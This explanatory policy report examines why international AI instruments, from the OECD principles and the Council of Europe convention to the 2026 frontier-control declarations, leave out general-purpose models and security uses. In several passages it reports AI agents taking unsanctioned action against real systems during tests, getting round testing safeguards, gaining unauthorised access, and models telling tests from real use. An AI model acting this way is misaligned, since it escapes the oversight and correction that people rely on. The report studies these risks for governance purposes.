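# Why international AI frameworks leave out general-purpose systems and frontier risk

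## What are general-purpose AI, frontier risk and the international instruments at issue?

International AI frameworks are texts in which governments set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. The earliest with wide backing date from 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy economies, adopted AI principles and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them. UNESCO, the G7, the Council of Europe and the United Nations General Assembly have since added their own, and a series of AI summits has produced more. Few of these texts are legally binding. Their drafters mostly had particular uses of AI in mind, such as screening job applicants or helping a court assess an offender.

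Governments now worry most about general-purpose AI models. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models to write software, answer expert questions in biology and operate a computer, and customers then use them for almost any purpose. The most serious dangers that scientists describe come from what these models can do, and much of that is determined before anyone chooses a use for them.

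### General-purpose AI, frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

General-purpose AI is a model or system that can do a wide range of tasks. Narrow AI does only one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the first AI summit. The report distinguishes a model, which is the trained program, from a system, which is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window or a content filter. "General-purpose AI" as a regulatory term goes back to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

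Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, a neural network adjusts its weights (the numbers that govern how it turns an input into an output) until it has picked up the patterns in a very large body of data. Post-training then refines the model for particular skills and behaviour. Some abilities emerge that nobody could have predicted, even with full knowledge of the set-up. Every product that runs on the model inherits its abilities and behaviour. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, but the images may turn up wherever the model is available.

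A model's abilities also depend on what happens after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Outsiders can also change a model after release by training it further on their own data. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for continuous monitoring. A developer's choices determine most of what a model can do, but a single inspection at release would miss some of it.

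Frontier AI means the general-purpose models at or near the most capable that exist at a given time. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when newer ones overtake it, even though it can still do the same range of tasks. The February 2026 safety report included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among its examples of language systems. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

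A label whose meaning shifts is awkward for lawyers, who tend to want a fixed threshold. One common substitute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and Schwab and colleagues use that law's definition to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Outside estimates of their compute suggest that, by this test, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models but not frontier ones.

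The other two terms compare AI with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, though the term has no agreed legal definition. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of these tasks. Any AGI would be general-purpose, but not all general-purpose AI is AGI. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to several related tasks, but it can't do most of the cognitive tasks humans can. Chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades, but they aren't superintelligent because they excel at only one task.

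### What the strongest models can do in late 2026

A widely used yardstick comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success. In its usual form, with a and b estimated separately for each agent, the curve is

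p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, where log t = a/b. If the horizon is two hours, METR predicts that the agent has an even chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not the agent's, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

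GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. On the original chart, the horizon had doubled every four months, or eightfold each year.

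The trend looks more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon is better read as a rough magnitude than as an exact number of hours.

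Time horizons also cover only work with clear instructions and a clear test of success. METR compares its human testers to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and most jobs are messier than its tasks. Newsroom America reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tried six models, including the two index leaders, on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. So the best public models are very general and, in some technical fields, very strong, but they still fall short of AGI as defined above.

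### Three frontier risks

The February safety report covers more risks from general-purpose AI, including fraud and effects on jobs. The three here depend most directly on how capable the leading models become.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. In the extreme case, AI operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for this extreme case. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems during tests.

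CBRN uplift is help from AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop or use. Researchers measure it by giving one group a model and another group only other resources, such as the internet, then comparing how they perform. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still holds people back.

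In a large-scale cyberattack, attackers use AI to break into many computer systems, or into ones that a society depends on, such as those that run power or transport. AI agents can already find software flaws and write malicious code, and one attacker can run many copies of an agent at once. Defenders have the same tools, and it isn't settled which side gains more.

In each case the dangerous ability is hard to separate from a useful one. A model that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can also find the flaw for an intruder. The choice between use-based and capability-based rules is so important for frontier AI for this reason. A use-based rule applies when somebody uses a system for a listed purpose, such as hiring or policing, while a capability-based rule applies once a model can do a certain thing, whatever its owner intends.

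Capability-based rules address the danger earlier, but they are harder to apply. A regulator can usually find out whether a police force uses face recognition, but it takes testing to find out whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues warn that test results from before release don't reliably predict real-world risk. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can more easily go unnoticed.

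### The parts of an international instrument

An instrument is any formal international text, such as a treaty or a declaration. Several of its parts together determine what it covers, as an imaginary agreement on AI in hiring shows.

The agreement opens with a definition of "AI system". A scope clause then limits it to systems that employers use to select applicants, and a carve-out exempts intelligence agencies. The main duty is to test for discrimination, and its addressee, the party that owes the duty, is the employer. Enforcement could mean fines, a right to go to court, or only a yearly report to a committee.

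Suppose a company has just trained a frontier model and its engineers are using it to write code. This is internal deployment, meaning use inside the company before, or without, a public release. The model easily meets the definition of an AI system, but it falls outside the scope clause because no employer is using it to choose applicants. The company has no duties as the model's developer, since the agreement places the duty on the deployer, the party that puts a system to use. If an employer later buys a hiring tool that runs on the model, the agreement will apply only to that employer and only to discrimination. It does not address whether the model could also help someone design a pathogen.

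An instrument can define AI broadly enough to plainly include frontier models and still leave them without rules, because of its scope clause or the parties it addresses. A carve-out can likewise exempt whole government departments.

Treaties normally place duties on states, so a government usually has to pass or apply a law of its own before a treaty's requirements apply to a company. The addressee can therefore be a state that promises to regulate developers. Such a promise binds developers less strongly than a direct order would, and it lets governments regulate them in different ways.

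### Treaties and non-binding texts

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification. Negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own procedures, often with a vote in parliament. Most treaties need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force. A signature alone normally shows an intention to join but does not bind the state to the treaty's main duties.

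Recommendations, declarations and voluntary codes, which lawyers often call soft law, do not bind governments under international law, though a government that ignores one may face criticism. But governments can agree on soft law quickly and use it to address companies directly, as the G7 did in its code of conduct for developers. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner's argument that voluntary commitments can, over time, become shared standards and market expectations that work much like regulation.

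No single body is in charge of this output. Kerry and colleagues think that is for the best, since a spread of overlapping forums can adapt faster than one global regulator; others, including the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have called for a body on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The main texts are these:

| Instrument | Year | Issuing body | Legal form | Subject |
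|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | OECD | Non-binding recommendation | Trustworthy AI and national AI policy |
| G20 AI Principles | 2019 | G20 | Non-binding principles | Human-centred AI, drawn from the OECD text |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | 2021 | UNESCO | Non-binding recommendation | Ethics and human rights across many policy fields |
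| Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct | 2023 | G7 | Voluntary principles and code | Organisations that develop advanced AI |
| Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence | 2024 | Council of Europe | Treaty, binding on its parties once in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| General Assembly resolutions on AI | From 2024 | UN General Assembly | Non-binding resolutions | Mainly development, access to AI and cooperation |
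| Global Digital Compact | 2024 | UN General Assembly | Non-binding compact | Digital cooperation, with a part on AI |
| AI summit texts | 2023–2026 | Governments at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | Non-binding declarations | Frontier safety at first, later also access and economic benefit |

The only treaty in the table shows how slowly a treaty can become binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU (Eunews, 2024). Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

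Ratifications have come more slowly. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, but in mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no ratification date for either. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after signing (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three of its member states, have ratified it and a three-month waiting period has passed. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

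## Do any international instruments address general-purpose AI directly?

Some do, and all of them are voluntary. The G7 produced the first in October 2023, and governments have added several since, including two in the autumn of 2026. The texts with the widest membership and the Council of Europe's treaty apply to AI systems of every kind and do not treat frontier models separately.

### Texts on AI systems in general

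Many later texts use the OECD's definition of an AI system. The current version, from November 2023, defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This covers both a spam filter and a frontier model behind a chat window. The OECD added the word "content" that year to make clear that the definition includes generative AI.

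Five of the OECD's AI principles are for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in a system's life cycle, and cover matters such as transparency, safety and accountability. Another five are recommendations to governments on subjects such as research funding and skills. The OECD revised the text in May 2024, citing the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI as a reason. One change relevant to loss of control is that AI actors should now, where appropriate, have a way to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in unwanted ways.

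None of the other general texts comes closer to a frontier rule. But the provision applies equally to a frontier model and a hotel's booking assistant, and it does not require anyone to show that the override would work on a system capable of bypassing it.

The G20 adopted the OECD's principles nearly verbatim in June 2019, which extended them to China, India, Russia and other countries outside the OECD. The G20 text has no override provision because the OECD added it in a revision five years later.

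UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation on AI in November 2021. Its drafters declined to give a single definition of AI because they thought any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, they described systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. The recommendation covers the whole life cycle from research onwards, so it applies to the training of a model. It is addressed mainly to governments but also contains guidance for companies. Its best-known provisions concern uses: AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and governments should introduce ethical impact assessments. Schwab and colleagues find that texts of this period, including the G20's and UNESCO's, distinguish between AI systems, if at all, by the context in which they are used.

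The UN General Assembly has dealt with AI mainly as a development issue. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. It covers non-military AI systems, encourages governments to promote testing and risk reduction before deployment, and calls on them to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China led resolution 78/311, adopted that July, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Neither resolution creates a category for general-purpose models or gives their developers specific duties.

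In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised two new UN bodies. Resolution 79/325 set them up in August 2025 as a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states taking part. The panel presented its first report there, and the report addressed frontier AI. It found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

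The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN therefore has a forum where governments can discuss frontier models and a scientific panel to inform them, but no rules about the models themselves.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention matters most for this question because its duties would legally bind the states that join. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. Article 2 repeats the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, so frontier models count as AI systems under the treaty. The articles that follow determine whether a rule applies to the companies that build them.

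Under Article 3, a state that joins the convention must apply it to AI activities by its public authorities and by private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, the state must "address" the risks in a manner consistent with the convention's purpose. It may apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it chooses.

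If a ministry uses a frontier model to sort benefit claims, the convention's full set of duties applies to the ministry. But the company that trained the model is a private actor, and its government may have chosen to address private actors through "other appropriate measures" instead. Ukraine did so when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Such measures could range from a strict licensing law to something close to guidance. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so governments have considerable room to decide what counts as appropriate.

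Under another part of Article 3, which affects frontier developers more, the convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems not yet made available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is modest for a hiring tool, which does harm when an employer uses it, but a frontier model acquires much of its dangerous ability during the period the exemption covers.

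The limits of this exemption are unclear. The article doesn't settle whether a company whose own engineers use a new model every day has "made it available for use". The exception for testing might also be wider than its drafters expected. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A government could reasonably argue that tests with such results can interfere with people's rights, but it could also argue that a breach of a company's server has little to do with human rights or democracy.

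Article 16 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should continue through a system's life cycle and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, the measures must require testing before a system's first use and again after any significant change. States must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

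Much of this would suit a frontier model well enough, but the measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. An assessor can ask what happens if a benefits tool wrongly rejects a claim, but it is much less clear what to ask about a model that will go into thousands of products, most of which nobody has thought of yet. The ban provision also concerns uses, so a state could follow it exactly without considering whether a model was too dangerous to train.

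Schwab and colleagues searched the convention for two risks that they treat as inherent in advanced general-purpose AI, loss of control and CBRN uplift, and found neither in the text. They also judged that Article 16 addresses AI systems broadly rather than the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in their study had negotiated or signed the convention, but Schwab and colleagues concluded that this gave none of the eight any duty directed at general-purpose AI.

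That finding is correct but narrow. The convention can still apply to frontier models, as the ministry example shows. A government could also present a law requiring testing of every frontier model before release as a way of carrying out Article 16, though the convention doesn't oblige it to pass one. The convention might also have influence beyond the duties it imposes. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legal article on the treaty, argues that the treaty's principles, which include reliability and risk management, can guide the development of human rights standards. This is plausible, but it would take years and depend on cases about particular people's rights.

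Even these duties were not yet in effect in mid-2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database listed the EU's ratification without a date of entry into force. Signatories could still act on the text before it took effect.

### Texts on advanced models

The G7's Hiroshima Process was the first multilateral initiative to define its scope by capability, according to Schwab and colleagues. The leaders published guiding principles and a code of conduct on 30 October 2023 for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", a group in which they placed the leading foundation models and generative AI. (A foundation model is a large model on which others build products, and in practice the term overlaps heavily with general-purpose AI.)

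Under the first of the code's eleven actions, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after deployment. The listed risks include CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also protect their models' weights from theft and publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. This text, agreed three years ago, therefore already contained most of what people now propose for frontier developers.

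The code is voluntary, though, and has no test for deciding which systems are among "the most advanced". It sets no compute threshold and no authority designates models, so each company decides for itself whether the code applies. To make compliance more visible, the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025, in which companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk. The OECD publishes their answers, so readers can compare companies, but only on what each chose to disclose.

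Political support for this process has been uneven. Schwab and colleagues count sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions among the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a wider group of supporting governments. An update to the reporting framework came out alongside the May 2026 meeting of the G7's digital and technology ministers. But Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts from the Évian summit in June, where the heads of several AI companies joined a working lunch.

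Two days after the G7 published its code, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, in England. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time, along with some narrow systems with comparably dangerous abilities. They recognised that such models could cause catastrophic harm, whether intended or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers have a particularly strong responsibility to make these systems safe.

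Despite this description of the danger, the governments at Bletchley agreed only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. They did not commit to passing any law. The declaration was valuable mainly because the United States and China accepted the same account of the problem.

Companies made the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework setting out those thresholds and how it planned to stay below them. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its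 threshold.

On paper, this last promise is stronger than anything in the convention because it could stop a company from training a model. But the company itself sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are enough. Two companies could build equally dangerous models and, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions about whether they may continue.

At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU issued a ministerial statement that was more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that it covered models that could evade human oversight or act without explicit human approval, and models that could help non-state groups advance chemical or biological weapons. Ministers also suggested criteria for judging a frontier model's risks, including its capabilities, limitations and propensities (how it tends to behave).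 They did not set a level of risk at which any government would have to intervene.

### The two declarations of autumn 2026

The summits in Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) gave more attention to access and economic benefit. Control of frontier AI became a central topic again on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, described it as a declaration by 22 countries that AI must stay under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and the signatures.

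The text had 22 signatories at its launch, but they came from 20 countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) confirms the number of countries. The two numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The other signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The text stayed open to other leaders.

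Its reasoning starts from recent events. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They then made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
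3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The last of these outlines a capability-based rule, but the leaders did not propose thresholds or a date for agreeing on them, and they asked states only to "explore" the idea. The first request is addressed to companies and includes "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make a test mandatory for competing companies, and the signatories did not promise to do so. Testing before deployment may also come too late for a model that a company already uses internally.

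Missing signatories limit the call further. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day. So, by the compute test that Schwab and colleagues use, none of the individual countries that signed at the launch was home to a frontier developer. Aguirre, who heads the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's calls for action but wanted far more: licences before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself.

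Some of the governments missing from the September call joined a second text seven weeks later. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories on 9 November. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, so this declaration, unlike the September call, has the agreement of firms that build frontier models. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta are not listed.

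The list of signatories changed quickly. An earlier version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, including LawZero, represented by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The later version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the civil society groups and the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also adds verification to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results.

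In Paris, developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to mechanisms for shutting down model operations under their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown commitment is significant because a company that honoured it could halt a misbehaving model before release, a stage to which the Council of Europe's convention mostly does not apply.

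Other parts of the document are weaker. Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the risk that outsiders will strip the safeguards from models whose weights are public. They support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, which leaves a company free to continue much as before. The signatories see value in sharing information about serious incidents and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The document has no penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the shutdown mechanisms exist.

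### Binding texts and frontier texts

These readings suggest that binding texts tend not to name frontier models. No text here that does name them is binding. The Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration, both Seoul texts and the two declarations of 2026 all single out advanced models, but none creates a duty in international law. A company that misrepresents how it keeps a promise made under one of these texts might face a claim under ordinary consumer or securities law, depending on the country and on what the company had told its customers or investors.

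The first half has much less support because it rests on a single treaty. Schwab and colleagues call the Council of Europe's convention the only binding international treaty on AI. A possible second is the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and 29 countries signed in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. Such an agreement can bind its members to run an organisation together without imposing any duty on the companies that train models.

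There is good evidence that binding rules can cover frontier models, and one treaty can't show otherwise. The Council of Europe adopted its convention more than six months after Hiroshima and Bletchley, when terms for advanced models were already available. In the same spring, the EU completed its AI Act, which defines general-purpose models and places legal duties on their developers. Some national rules also include a definition. Of the twenty binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined across their jurisdictions, five defined general-purpose AI or an equivalent, while fifteen imposed duties without defining it. Nearly half of the non-binding instruments and strategies had a definition, so governments evidently find it easier to be precise when less depends on it.

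A treaty that names frontier models could still achieve little if it exempted research or let each state choose its own "appropriate measures". A treaty could also cover these models without naming them, by requiring developers to test any model above a certain level of capability before using it internally.

The Paris Declaration comes closest to joining the two kinds of text. Its signatories promised to comply strictly, at every stage of a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The strength of that promise therefore depends on each country's standards. Finland, France and the Netherlands apply EU law. Schwab and colleagues found that, as of 30 July 2026, none of the non-EU jurisdictions in their sample, which include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

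## Why do the instruments exclude national security and military activity?

Governments treat defence and intelligence as their own responsibility and are reluctant to let outsiders scrutinise them. Some of the bodies that wrote the main AI texts also had no authority over defence. The Council of Europe's convention, the EU's AI Act and the UN's new AI bodies therefore leave out military activity, and the convention and the Act leave out national security as well. Some of these exclusions are much wider than others, which matters for frontier models because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army.

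### The convention's exemptions

Article 3 of the convention has separate clauses for national security, national defence and research. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption rests on the understanding that the state will still follow international law, including human rights law, and respect its own democratic institutions.

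The treaty doesn't define national security, so each state judges for itself what counts. A conference of the states that join can later recommend an interpretation, but it won't be binding. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the exemption applies whoever carries out the activity, so it can also cover an AI company working for an intelligence agency. Under the report's interpretation, the treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security isn't at stake. The treaty also covers "dual use" systems, which have both security and other purposes, to the extent that they are intended for the other purposes.

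Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention altogether and, unlike the national security exemption, does not mention human rights or democratic institutions. A government that classes a project as defence rather than national security therefore avoids even a reminder of them.

Much military and frontier work could fall under the research exemption in Article 3(3), although the exemption isn't about security as such. Babická and Giacomin note in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the convention's original version expressly applied to the design and development of AI systems. Some of that coverage remains, since States must still exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research. According to the explanatory report, a system is also expected in principle to comply with the convention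 in its design and development once it is available for use. A developer that plans to release a model therefore has some reason to keep good records during training, even though the convention doesn't yet apply.

### The AI Act and the UN bodies

Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not affect the national security powers of EU member states. It also exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower than the convention's. Under recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that markets a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act. An army can still use that system for defence without following the Act, but the Act applies if the police use it for ordinary law enforcement.

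The exemption refers only to AI systems, while the same article's exemptions for scientific research and for development before release mention both systems and models. Read literally, the exemption doesn't release the developer of a general-purpose model from the Act's duties for the model itself, even when the model is put to military use. A court could read the clause more broadly, but the difference in wording is hard to dismiss.

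The exemption grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's original proposal mentioned only "military purposes", and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that neither the proposal nor the EU treaties defined the phrase. National security was added later. Negotiators settled the final wording in the last stage of talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers.

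Governments spent the first half of 2025 negotiating the UN resolution that set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and successive drafts limited it more explicitly to non-military AI. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described the earlier Global Digital Compact. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the third draft, of 24 June, added a statement that the resolution concerned non-military AI. The United Nations draft of 17 July extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept that wording.

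Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned during the talks that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems with clear human rights implications. The final wording excludes AI "for military purposes", which is narrower than excluding any AI that an army might use. The panel can study how well a frontier model finds software flaws, but it can't assess what a military cyber unit does with such a model, even if that use poses the greatest danger.

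### The reasons for leaving security out

The argument from reserved powers is strongest in the EU, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also cites this article to justify the military exclusion, along with the special character of EU defence policy, which is subject to public international law. The recital treats international law as better suited than a product regulation to governing lethal force and other military uses of AI.

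Even so, the EU's Court of Justice has not accepted that invoking "national security" is enough to put a matter beyond EU law. In 2020 it held that EU privacy law still applied to telecoms companies when national laws made them keep or hand over customers' data for security purposes. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the Act's exemption contravenes the court's earlier case law, and that a future ruling could narrow it. It also says that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which isn't. A system that scans a crowd for a known terrorist could plausibly fall under either.

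The Council of Europe's founding statute explains why its AI convention exempts national defence, but not why it exempts national security. The statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, and the drafters of the convention copied that wording into Article 3(4). Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Icelandic parliamentarian who examined the draft for the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, pointed out in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the statute has no such exclusion for national security. She also noted that the Council's updated data protection treaty applies to processing for national security, with exceptions and restrictions.

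Secrecy is a more practical concern. The convention requires states to ensure that people have enough information to contest decisions in which AI played a substantial part, and to seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they're dealing with an AI system. An intelligence service could hardly tell a suspected spy that a model is reading their messages. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to exempt the service from notifying its targets, but a much weaker reason to exempt it from testing the model before first use, since it could test in secret and would presumably want to anyway.

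Another reason was the need to win signatures. The Council of Europe wanted countries outside Europe to join the treaty, and it let eleven of them, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, take part in the talks. A drafting group open only to potential parties met before each plenary session. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend only the plenaries, reported that this group settled some of the final compromises on scope so late that there was no time for meaningful analysis or debate.

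It is hard to tell how many signatures the treaty gained because of the security exemption. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, but that was a separate dispute about private companies. They also report that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of security and defence so that the treaty would match the AI Act. The exemption therefore can't simply have been a concession to secure American participation, because a major European negotiator wanted it too.

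### The dispute over blanket exemptions

Critics objected to excluding a whole field of activity from the treaty, though they accepted that security sometimes justifies limits on people's rights. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March, urged negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence and to cover public and private bodies equally. About 100 organisations signed it, including Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and EUROMIL, which represents military associations and trade unions.

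*Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* sets out the legal argument. It is a position paper from the Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO), which represents civil society at the Council of Europe. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict rights such as privacy and free expression on security grounds, but only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. National courts have some leeway in applying this test, but they can't disregard the rights altogether. CINGO wanted the AI treaty either to use the same test or not to mention national security at all.

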